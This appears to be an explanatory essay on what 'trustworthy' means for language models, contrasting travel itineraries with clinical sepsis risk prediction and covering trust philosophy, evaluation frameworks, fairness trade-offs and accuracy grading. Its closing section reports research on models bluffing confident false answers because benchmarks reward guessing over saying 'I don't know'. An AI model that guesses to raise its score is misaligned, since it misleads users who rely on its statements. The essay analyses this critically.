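# Trustworthiness in Language Models: Why It Is Hard to Define and How the Standard Changes from Travel Advice to Clinical Prediction

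## Trust, trustworthiness and the two uses compared

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. These models have many uses, and people ask whether they are trustworthy in nearly every one. For example, a traveler might ask a chatbot for a weekend itinerary in Lisbon, while a hospital might send a model a patient's record and ask how likely the patient is to develop sepsis, a potentially fatal condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The same model may produce both answers.

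The traveller needs the museum to exist and be open on Saturday, a walk listed as twenty minutes to take about that long, and the plan to avoid stairs, which she said she cannot manage. The plan does not have to be the best possible or match the one her neighbour would get. The hospital needs a risk estimate that fits how often similar patients fall ill, and it needs nearly the same estimate if a nurse submits the same record twice. It does not need the answer to be readable. If "trustworthy" means something different in each case, then perhaps a model can be called trustworthy or untrustworthy only for a particular use. Whether that is right depends on how these models work and on what trust is.

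### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.) In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one of these words at random, weighted by probability, which is called sampling. It then adds the word to the end of the text and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so "all the" should turn up in about 0.44 × 0.77, or 34%, of runs. The program keeps drawing and adding words until the answer is complete.

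So in about one run in three, the same model with the same opening would have written "the" instead of "all", and every later word would have depended on that. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the same explanation for why one question can get different answers at different times. Its example is "Instead of turning left, she turned", which can continue with "right", "around" or "back".

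The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, to improve its predictions. Then they train it further on questions paired with answers and commands paired with suitable responses, a stage that Jurafsky and Martin call instruction tuning. The model learns facts the same way it learns grammar. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a well-trained model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then, after "Charles", to "Darwin". When the probable continuation is false, the model produces a hallucination, a fluent, false statement presented as fact. People use the model as part of a larger system, which can add other ways of finding facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models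 with a chat interface, web access and other components.

A language model also produces a risk estimate by predicting text, so it is easy to confuse the probability of a word with the probability of an illness. If the hospital's model writes "12%", it has sampled those characters as it would any other text. The hospital could instead ask whether the patient will develop sepsis and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Jurafsky and Martin use the same method to classify the sentiment of a sentence, with "positive" and "negative" as the words. Either way, the number comes from predicting text, and only a comparison with patients' outcomes can show whether it reflects their risk.

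### The missing specification

An engineer designs a footbridge to carry a specified load, and a clinical thermometer comes with a specified range and margin of error. Anyone with the right equipment can test whether the bridge or thermometer meets its specification. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specifications* that systems built on language models mostly lack such specifications, and that this holds back attempts to make them reliable.

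A task's specification can be divided into a statement specification, which describes what the task should accomplish, and a solution specification, which describes how to verify a result. The instruction "solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, because the goal is clear and a reader can check the answers 0, 1 and −1 by putting them back into the equation. The request "Plan me a nice weekend in Lisbon" doesn't specify what would make the weekend nice or how to check the plan.

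Language models have no task written down in advance because of how developers make them and what they make them for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose AI as software that can perform a variety of tasks because it has learned patterns from large amounts of data, whereas conventional software follows instructions that somebody wrote by hand. The user supplies the task in ordinary language, which leaves things out. In an example from Stoica and colleagues, a woman wants to know how long it takes to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. She does not mention the states or the car, and the system gives her the flight time from Venice, Italy, to Paris, France. It is hard to call that answer simply wrong, since it would have served most people who typed those words. The system could have asked which cities she meant, or stated its assumptions so that she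 could correct them.

Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every specification short of a formal, mathematical one contains some ambiguity. They list partial remedies that developers already use: general rules against harmful outputs, code that filters inputs and outputs, and required answer formats. The bridge and the chatbot therefore differ in degree, though the difference is large. A rule against harmful advice applies to every task but does not define a correct answer to any of them. A required format can guarantee that the hospital receives a number between 0 and 100, but the number can still be wrong.

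The model's makers cannot fill this gap in general, but the people who use the model can often fill it for their own case. Once the hospital asks for the probability that an adult inpatient will meet its criteria for sepsis within the next 24 hours, it has a prediction it can test. The test comes from the use, which means a task together with the people who do it, the decision it informs and the checks around it.

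### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing she trusts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes this distinction for dealings between people, and *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) makes it for machines. A traveller trusts a chatbot when she books a non-refundable room on its recommendation, knowing that she will lose the money if the hotel turns out to be an hour from the centre. A sepsis model that would give a ward sound estimates is trustworthy for that job even if nobody on the ward has ever used it.

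Reliance differs from both trust and trustworthiness. It means acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. If a hospital requires nurses to call a doctor whenever a model's risk estimate passes a set level, a nurse who considers the model worthless still relies on it each time she makes such a call.

Many philosophers would object that nobody can trust a chatbot in the proper sense of the word. We rely on an alarm clock to ring, and we are disappointed when it fails, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out Annette Baier's view that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. Katherine Hawley argues instead that it is to rely on them to keep a commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat what is left, I rely on her, but she has made no commitment to me and owes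 me no apology if she finishes it. Whether a language model could have goodwill or make a commitment is at best an open question.

This makes no difference to the traveller or the hospital, however. The same encyclopedia describes a thinner notion from Paul Faulkner, predictive trust, which means relying on another party and believing that it will come through. This kind of trust can be disappointed but not betrayed. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) use a similar notion in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. On their account, a person trusts a model when she believes that it can keep to some explicit or implicit "contract" and accepts that she is vulnerable if it does not. Because they hold that trust requires risk, they object that experiments asking people whether they trust a model on some trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

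Trust and trustworthiness are separate, so either can occur without the other. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Good interfaces and good predictions often go together, since a well-funded project can pay for both. But the interface does not cause the predictions, and this user would trust the model just as much if its predictions got worse. They call such trust unwarranted and propose to detect it by measuring how much people trust the model, then measuring again after damaging the model or replacing it with one that is always right. To the extent that the trust was warranted, it will change. They accept an odd consequence of this definition, which is that a person can have unwarranted trust in a trustworthy model, in which case nothing will go wrong, but only by luck.

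Trust also varies with the person. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* cites a meta-analysis in which a person's expertise and personality traits predicted trust in AI, and neither is a property of the system. So trust can exceed a system's trustworthiness, which leads to misuse, or fall short of it, which leads to disuse. A doctor whose last alarm system gave constant false alarms may ignore a new one that works, and so miss a warning about a patient. Misuse includes over-reliance, which Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe as people failing to correct a system's wrong recommendations. This can happen without trust, since a tired nurse with twelve patients may let a bad recommendation stand because she has no time to question it.

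### Trusting a system to do a particular thing

We seldom trust anyone without limit. You might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Russell Hardin's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is "A trusts B to do X". Philosophers call this three-place trust because the formula has three places to fill. The traveller might trust a chatbot to suggest a neighbourhood to stay in, but not to tell her whether she needs a visa.

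When the trusted party is a machine, the third place in the relation, what it is trusted to do, must be specified carefully. Jacovi and colleagues insist that the contract be explicit and include the context. A model that classifies medical samples can do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with unusual features, though the task is nominally the same. They also give the example of a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. If it is usually right about one recognisable group and usually wrong about the rest, a user who can tell the groups apart has good reason to trust it with the first group, despite its overall accuracy.

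Not everyone accepts that three-place trust is the basic kind, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two arguments against it. Faulkner points out that an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love and friendship, and hardly anyone thinks that Antony's love for Cleopatra consists in loving her for particular things. Perhaps they are right about people. When we know a person's character in one setting, we expect it to be the same in the next, and it often is. We have much less reason to expect this consistency from language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged" because the same system can excel at a difficult test and fail at a basic task. If someone says only that they trust a chatbot, we learn about their attitude but get no claim about the chatbot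 that we could check.

Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote a person's trust as T(u, s, a), where u is the user, s the system and a the context. Their two examples, a doctor using a diagnostic system in a critical care unit and a student using a music recommender on a college campus, are close to the two uses compared here. The institute withdrew the draft in January 2023, so it has no standing as guidance, but the notation helps distinguish trust from trustworthiness. The formula describes how much the user trusts the system, which depends partly on her personality. Her personality has no bearing on whether the system deserves that trust, but her ability to check the answer does, because it changes what happens after an error.

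### What the two uses consist of

In travel advice, a person describes a trip and the system returns open-ended text. Many answers are acceptable, and two good itineraries for Lisbon might not share a single restaurant. Some of the text is factual, such as opening hours and fares, and some is a matter of taste. The user can often check the facts on a map or a museum's website before she spends anything. She decides what to do with the advice, and she usually bears the consequences if it is bad.

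Clinical prediction means estimating the probability that a particular patient has a condition or will have a given outcome. For example, a model might receive a patient's record and return a probability, p, that the patient will develop sepsis within a stated period. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient develops sepsis in that period and 0 if not. One patient's outcome shows little about whether the estimate was right, because one in ten patients with a true risk of 10% will still develop sepsis. But the hospital can record the outcomes of thousands of patients and check whether they agree with the predictions. Patients usually cannot check the number and may not know it exists, though they are the ones who suffer if a doctor acts on a bad estimate. How accurate the estimate must be depends partly on what they stand to lose.

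Individual answers are easier to check in travel advice than in clinical prediction, but overall accuracy is harder to measure. A traveller can check her own itinerary today, though it would be hard to say what a correct score for a thousand itineraries was. A doctor at the bedside cannot look up whether tonight's estimate is right, even if the hospital can score a thousand estimates next month.

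Answering a patient's health question is a third activity, and it is easily confused with clinical prediction because both are medical. For example, a woman might tell a chatbot that she has had a fever for two days and her heart is racing, and ask whether she should see a doctor. The reply is open-ended text, like the itinerary, and several different replies might be good. Unlike the traveller, she often cannot check the reply, and she may have as much to lose as the patient on the ward. The reply also does not normally contain a probability that anyone could later compare with an outcome. A chatbot's clear explanation of sepsis to a relative does not show that it can estimate a patient's risk reliably, and a model that estimates risk reliably may be unable to explain anything.

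## Why the definitions disagree

Researchers who study different uses of language models define trustworthiness differently, as we would expect if it depends on the use. In *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) searched the Web of Science, a database of academic research, for papers on language models or generative AI that also mentioned trust or ethics. They found 2,006 papers from between 2019 and February 2025, of which 68 had a word beginning with "trust" in the abstract. They read those 68 and found that 18 defined trust or trustworthiness, some only by implication.

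One of the 18 papers, on answering questions in conversation, calls a system trustworthy if it can detect when it lacks the evidence to answer and so avoids a false reply. Another, from a conference on military communications, requires a system to be deployable as it stands and able to withstand attack. A paper in applied linguistics defines trust as confidence that the system's data and output are impartial. One author rejects the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it makes machines sound human. A chatbot could meet one of these definitions and fail another. It might decline a question about Lisbon when it lacks the evidence to answer but still favour some visitors over others, or it might be impartial but easy to trick.

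However, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues mark four of the 18 definitions as not explicit or not formal. Two others are nearly identical: both define trust as a belief that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Some papers define the user's attitude and others describe the system, so part of the disagreement is only apparent. Some of the other 50 papers may also define the word, since the researchers excluded some because they couldn't access the text. They also left out preprints, where much work on language models first appears. The study therefore establishes that published definitions differ, but not how common each one is.

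Its ranking of terms deserves less weight. The researchers report that transparency came up 12 times, ahead of explainability and reliability with nine each, and say they counted these from the synonyms they recorded for each definition. But transparency appears among the synonyms for only five of the 18 definitions.

Most attempts to define trustworthiness list properties, borrow a model of trust between people, or tie trust to a stated commitment.

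### Lists of properties

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published the non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which lists seven requirements. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which lists seven characteristics. Both cover all kinds of AI. TrustLLM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024 specifically for language models, lists eight dimensions. The table matches items from the three lists as closely as their wording allows. The narrower factors in the EU column come from the breakdown by Jacovi and colleagues.

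| What the item concerns | EU expert group | NIST | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Accuracy, a factor under technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Truthfulness |
| Dependable behaviour | Reliability and reproducibility, factors under technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Robustness |
| Avoiding harm | Technical robustness and safety | Safe | Safety |
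| Resisting attack | Resilience to attack, a factor under technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | No separate item |
| Personal data | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy |
| Fair treatment | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness |
| Openness and explanation | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
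| Answering for results | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate item | No separate item |
| Effects on society and nature | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item | No separate item |
| The model's own moral conduct | No separate item | No separate item | Machine ethics |

All three lists include privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. They differ most on things outside the model. Only the EU group gives human oversight its own heading, and because a hospital arranges that oversight, nobody could assess it by testing the model alone. Only TrustLLM gives truthfulness its own heading, which suits systems that mainly produce statements. In the EU list, accuracy is one of 25 factors and has the same standing as eco-friendly design.

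For the hospital, the most important omission is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It could fall under "valid and reliable" or "accuracy", but none of the lists has a heading for it. A developer could work through every heading without checking whether about 10% of patients given a 10% risk fall ill. The traveller might want usability, which the lists also omit. Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, counts it among the properties that people already expect of any computing system, along with reliability, security and privacy. She adds five more for AI, including fairness, explainability and "probabilistic accuracy under uncertainty", which is closer to what the hospital needs.

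Adding the missing items would not make a definition complete, because new kinds of system can fail in new ways. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, study AI systems that revise themselves. They cite NIST's framework, then organise their own requirements under four themes, one of which is that improvements be genuine and lasting. That requirement would make little sense for a system that never changes. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) describes a much longer list, a taxonomy by Newman with 150 properties.

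The lists differ on whether trustworthiness is the overall category or one item within it. A review of 200 documents on AI ethics, which Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues summarise, groups trustworthiness with reliability, safety and security under a single principle, whereas in NIST's framework reliability is a component of trustworthiness.

A list is most useful as a set of reminders. It can prompt the hospital to ask who can access patients' records, or the traveller to wonder what happens to the medical details she typed in. But neither can learn from the list how much of each property is enough.

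### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published a model of trust within organisations, which many researchers have since applied to machines. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues write in their introduction that most of the papers they reviewed build on this model, but by their own count only six of the 18 definitions do.

Singh and Mayer's *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* restates the model of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party for a particular purpose when one cannot monitor or control that party. Three judgements support trust. Ability is how good the other party is at the task, benevolence is how far it seeks the truster's benefit, and integrity is how consistently it follows values that the truster accepts. A truster can rate the same party high on one and low on another. In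 their example, a bank's system favours married couples in mortgage decisions. A married couple who think this unfair to single people may judge the system high in benevolence towards themselves but low in integrity.

Benevolence concerns whose interests a system serves, which a list of properties can easily miss. Suppose a chatbot describes every hotel in Lisbon accurately, but the company behind it puts the hotels that pay the highest commission at the top. The advice does not serve the traveller, even though none of it is false. In the hospital, someone has to choose the level of risk at which the system alerts a doctor. The model's estimates would be the same whether they chose that level to catch sepsis early or to keep the number of alerts down because the ward is short of staff.

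These examples also show that the benevolence, or lack of it, belongs to people. Singh and Mayer accept this and apply the model to the technology together with the organisation that runs it. They warn that attributing a mind to the software can hide what the people and organisations contribute. Other researchers are less careful. One definition in the bibliometric study describes benevolence as the AI's own intent to act in users' best interests.

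Another problem with the model is that Singh and Mayer define trustworthiness as the truster's evaluation of the other party. A chatbot that seems able and kind is then trustworthy to anyone it impresses, regardless of the quality of its answers. This evaluation may be sensible to measure when predicting whether people will use a system, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether they should. Two researchers can both report on "trustworthiness" when one has given users a questionnaire and the other has tested a language model.

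To assess a system, Singh and Mayer use a grid that crosses the three judgements with four concerns (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency), with questions in each of the 12 cells. They propose adding up the results by row or column, but good marks can then make up for bad ones. A sepsis model that gives patients who develop sepsis no higher scores than anyone else is useless, even if its developers are honest, explain it clearly and correct it promptly. The traveller can be more forgiving of an honest but patchy guide, since she can look up the opening hours of a museum it recommends.

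### Keeping a contract

Jacovi and colleagues define a model as trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract, without reference to intentions or impressions. A person's trust that the model will keep the contract is warranted if this capability caused the trust.

Warranted trust can arise in two ways, which Jacovi and colleagues illustrate with doctors. A patient might trust one doctor because she cites respectable studies for her claims, and another because he has made correct diagnoses for years, even if the patient doesn't know how he reaches them. Trust in a model is intrinsic if it comes from understanding how the model reaches its output and finding that process sound, and extrinsic if it comes from the model's performance. A hospital can seldom follow the workings of a large language model, so it will depend mostly on extrinsic trust, which is only as good as the test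 behind it. The test cases must resemble the patients on the ward and have correct outcomes attached, and conditions must not have changed much since the test. The test must also measure what the contract covers. A high average score, for example, does not show that a model performs equally well for two groups of patients.

The word "contract" may suggest more assurance than it gives, because a contract can set a low standard. If a chatbot's terms of service promise only text that may contain mistakes, the chatbot meets those terms even when it sends a traveller to a museum that closed years ago. Jacovi and colleagues allow for implicit contracts, such as the expectation that a recommended museum exists, but then someone has to work out what those contracts contain.

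"Capable of maintaining" also doesn't specify how often the system may fail. A traveller may regard a chatbot as meeting the contract even if one in 50 of its recommendations is wrong, but a hospital whose model missed one patient in 50 would want to know who those patients were and what happened to them. The contract therefore has to state an acceptable failure rate.

Still, this approach suits both uses better than the other two because each use can have its own contract. The traveller's contract might be that the places exist and open at the stated times, that the route has no stairs, and that the system flags anything it could not check. The hospital's might be that, on its own wards this year, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk develop sepsis within 24 hours, with similar agreement at other risk levels. Lists of properties can help people write such contracts, and Jacovi and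 colleagues propose using the EU requirements in this way. Their definition does not specify what a contract should contain, so the people who use the system have to decide.

### Whether a machine can be trustworthy at all

Some philosophers think all of these definitions start from a mistake. Thomas Metzinger was one of the 52 members of the EU expert group, and when its guidelines appeared he called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)," he wrote, in a piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also accused the project of "ethics washing", using moral language to avoid real constraints. These charges are separate, since a company could misuse a coherent idea and people could honestly support an incoherent one.

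The conceptual charge draws on the distinction between trust, which depends on another person's goodwill, and mere reliance. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) illustrates this distinction with a local shop where somebody has poisoned the food. We may have to keep shopping there, and we may rely on other people's fear of the new security guards to stop them from poisoning the food, but we no longer trust those people.

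Baier's examples of trust include a traveller and a patient. We trust strangers in foreign cities to give us honest directions, or to tell us if they do not know the way, and we trust doctors with our bodily safety. The traveller wants the same honesty from a chatbot, but she cannot explain her expectation by saying that it wishes her well. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this point to the clinic, arguing that an AI system, unlike a human clinician, has no goodwill towards patients and no motivation to act in their interests.

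Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, turns this into an argument against the EU group. He distinguishes three accounts of trust, all of which require confidence in the other party, a belief in its competence, and vulnerability to what it does. The rational account requires nothing more, because it defines trust as a prediction. The affective account also requires the other party to act from goodwill, and the normative account requires it to act from a commitment to what it ought to do. AI can meet the conditions of the rational account, but Ryan holds that these describe reliance, not trust. AI cannot meet the conditions of the other two, since it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. He concludes that calling AI trustworthy devalues trust between people, encourages us to treat machines as human, and draws attention away from the people who are responsible.

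The definitions disagree about whether the rational account leaves out something essential. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises an example that Ryan uses to argue that it does. A sexist boss has so far done nothing inappropriate to the women who currently work for him. They may consider him reliable, but they would not call him trustworthy, even though a prediction based on his past behaviour might favour him.

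The example is persuasive, but perhaps for a reason that does not help Ryan's argument. The boss's motives matter partly because they help us predict what he might do when circumstances change, for instance if nobody is watching. A machine with a good record may also perform badly on cases that people have not tested, but we can investigate this without asking about its motives. If motives mattered only for prediction, better testing would answer the objection.

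Baier suggests reading trust as "A trusts B with valued thing C", where B usually has some discretion over how to look after C. We do not give a babysitter complete instructions. We expect her to comfort a crying child and not to paint the nursery purple, however kindly she means it. We rely on her goodwill and good sense to cover whatever we did not mention. A language model often receives equally incomplete instructions, as when a traveller asks for a nice weekend, but its users have no goodwill to rely on, so they have to specify more of what they want or check more of what they get.

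Those who defend the idea of trustworthy machines reply in several ways. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "trust" in a broader sense than most philosophers do, partly because in everyday speech the word often means relying on a system's ability to do what people expect of it. A bolder reply is that there can be things a machine ought to do even if it has no conscience. We say that a thermometer ought to show the right temperature and that one reading two degrees low is a bad thermometer. Its function sets the standard, and we could call it trustworthy if it dependably meets it. This reply works well for a model built only to estimate the risk of sepsis, but less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no single function until someone uses it for a particular task.

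Another reply is that the moral part of trustworthiness belongs to the people behind the machine. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. This view is closer to the EU group's position than the dispute suggests. Ryan reports that the group applied trustworthiness to the technology, to the designers and organisations behind it, and to the wider social and technical systems around it. Ryan rejects only the claim about the technology.

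There is some evidence that people do think of trust in this way. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2024), Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed seven people who develop AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions. They found that other people influenced trust in a system more than the system's features did. The sample was small, and they recruited it partly through friends and colleagues. The finding is also about what makes people trust a system, which may differ from what makes the system trustworthy.

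Judging the institution is not enough either, because a conscientious hospital can buy a bad model and a dishonest company can sell a good one. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* points out that a government or company could use a robust, reliable and largely transparent system for purposes that its regulators never intended. A use can therefore fail because the model does not fulfill the contract, or because the people in charge chose a contract that serves someone else.

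We can reasonably call a machine trustworthy in the thin sense that it dependably does a stated job, as long as nobody takes this to mean that it cares or can answer for what it does. Critics who prefer the word "reliable" lose nothing of practical importance, since the hospital needs the same evidence under either name. The remaining moral questions are about people. The traveller has reason to be disappointed if her chatbot gets a hotel detail wrong, but she has reason to feel betrayed by the company if it secretly took money to recommend the hotel.

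### Conflicting properties and changing weights

Even if everyone agreed on which properties matter and who is responsible for them, some of the properties would still conflict. Even different measures of one property, such as fairness, can conflict. Suppose that 20 of 100 older patients and 10 of 100 younger ones are going to develop sepsis, and that a perfect model raises an alarm for exactly those 30. It makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies the fairness measure called equalised error rates. But it raises an alarm for 20% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones, so it fails demographic parity, which requires the same percentage in both groups. To satisfy demographic parity, the model would have to miss some of the older patients who are falling ill, raise false alarms for some of the younger ones, or both. Jacovi and colleagues note that no solution can satisfy all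 the formal measures of fairness.

Different items on the lists can also conflict. The traveller gets a better plan if she tells the chatbot exactly what is wrong with her knee, but she gives up some privacy by doing so. Jacovi and colleagues mention trade-offs between robustness and accuracy, and between simplicity and equity. Under the EU list, developers should acknowledge and evaluate such trade-offs, but someone still has to decide how to resolve them.

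How to weigh the qualities of a trustworthy model depends on its use. Suppose one model scores 9 out of 10 for helpful prose and 5 for consistency, meaning that it gives the same answer each time, while another scores 4 and 9. If a traveller gives prose a weight of 0.7 and consistency 0.3, the first model wins by 7.8 to 5.5. If a hospital uses weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the second wins by 8.5 to 5.4. Even then, a weighted average is the wrong test for the hospital because it lets good prose offset inconsistency, and no quality of prose would make up for a risk estimate that changed whenever a nurse resubmitted the same record.

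None of these difficulties is unique to language models. Car buyers also weigh conflicting properties differently, since a heavier body may protect passengers better but burns more fuel. But a car has a specification, so two buyers who want different cars can still agree on whether the brakes work. We call a friend trustworthy in the full moral sense without any specification, but we don't usually need to score her against other friends before relying on her. People try to compare language models the way they compare cars, but without a specification, and using a word of praise they learned to apply to friends. That praise is also worth money to anyone selling a model, so sellers have a reason to prefer whichever definition their product already meets.

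## Accuracy: what counts as a correct answer

The EU, NIST and TrustLLM lists all include correct output in some form. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct by a stated criterion, which is easy to set for a yes-or-no label. If a model labels 1,000 patients according to whether they will develop sepsis, and the hospital later finds that 930 of the labels were right, the accuracy is 93%. The meaning of this figure is clear, but a model could reach a similar one by answering "no" for every patient when few fall ill.

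Suppose the traveller asks about a museum in Lisbon, and the chatbot replies that it opens at ten, that admission is free on Sundays and that a tram stops outside. If the free Sundays ended last year, the reply is partly right and partly out of date. If the museum closes on Mondays and she plans to go on a Monday, every sentence can be true and she will still find it closed. If only residents of Portugal get in free, the reply is right for residents but not for visitors. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error, in which a chatbot advising people in Britain recommended calling Triple Zero, the emergency number in Australia.

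An accuracy score also depends on whether the grader marks the whole response or each sentence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats an open-ended response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though it adds that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. Under this rule, a twenty-sentence biography with one false sentence scores zero, while marking each sentence separately would give it 95%.

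### Turning text into a score

The easiest way to grade text is to compare it with an answer key. An exact comparison would reject a correct answer with a spelling mistake, so Bean and colleagues, who asked people to name medical conditions, accepted any answer that differed from one on their list by no more than 20% of its characters. They chose this limit by scoring 200 answers by hand, and it misjudged only four of them, accepting two wrong answers and rejecting two correct ones. But because the method compares letters rather than meanings, it can accept "hypotension" (low blood pressure) when the correct answer is "hypertension" (high blood pressure), since the words differ by only two characters.

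Examiners can avoid this problem by making the model choose from a few options, but the options can change the answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models the case of a patient whose asthma attack needed emergency care. When limited to a letter from A to D, three of the models chose the emergency department in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 runs. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care in all 25. The other two models were right every time in either format. In a larger comparison on 60 cases, however, free-text answers to patient-style messages scored 78.7%, against 81.8% for letters chosen in the original exam format. Adding a few points to every multiple-choice score therefore wouldn't correct for the format.

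Experts can grade more flexibly than a fixed key allows, for example by accepting a synonym or marking down a reply that leaves out an important warning. But they disagree with one another. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician re-examine 15 answers chosen because they were hard to grade, and the physician's own view of how urgently the patient needed care fell within the official range for only six. Disagreement is probably less common on ordinary answers. Bean and colleagues dealt with disagreement by having three doctors revise each case until all three agreed on what the patient should do. This produces a clean key, but it removes the cases on which doctors would differ, which also occur among real patients.

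Since experts are slow and expensive, many researchers now use another language model as the judge. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two models to decide which of four levels of urgency each free-text answer recommended. The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the answers. The physician re-examined 15 answers, and his or her reading of what they literally recommended matched at least one judge every time and both judges ten times. The judges had mostly read the answers correctly, and the remaining dispute was about which recommendations were medically right.

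Judging whether a statement is true is harder than judging what it recommends. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders may sometimes mark an incorrect bluff as correct. A grader without access to a museum's opening hours is in much the same position as the traveller, and both may accept a plausible but wrong answer.

### Hallucination and the reward for guessing

Bluffs of this kind are hallucinations. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of early 2025, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

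Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. Imagine giving a model a mixture of statements, half of them true and half false, and asking of each one whether it is valid. Any language model can do this job after a fashion, because we can count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does this job badly must also generate false statements:

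error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text at the cut-off. For birthdays, V/E is tiny, since each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The paper argues that δ is normally small after initial training, which adjusts the probabilities to fit the text. That leaves roughly twice the misclassification rate.

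Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. For such facts, the expected error rate is at least the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, then about a fifth of the next catch will probably belong to species not seen before. Similarly, we can use the number of facts that appear once in the training text to estimate how many others never appear.

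A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know". Their explanation for why developers' later training doesn't teach models to abstain, or decline to answer when unsure, is that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

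Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first answers those 60 and declines the rest. The second also guesses at the other 40 and gets four right. The second model would score higher on accuracy, 64% to 60%, even though it made 36 false statements and the first made none. A traveller would be better off with the first model if she can look up the rest herself. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and that wrong answers should be penalised accordingly. This leaves open how large the penalty should be for a particular use.

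The argument is weakest where it moves from incentives to causes. The proof and the survey of tests show that guessing raises scores, but they don't show how much of a chatbot's hallucination comes from pursuing those scores, or how much would disappear if the scoring changed. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on people's preferences, among other methods, has reduced hallucination, and this happened while the usual tests still rewarded guessing. Right-or-wrong scoring is probably a real obstacle to better behaviour, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is the main reason hallucination persists.

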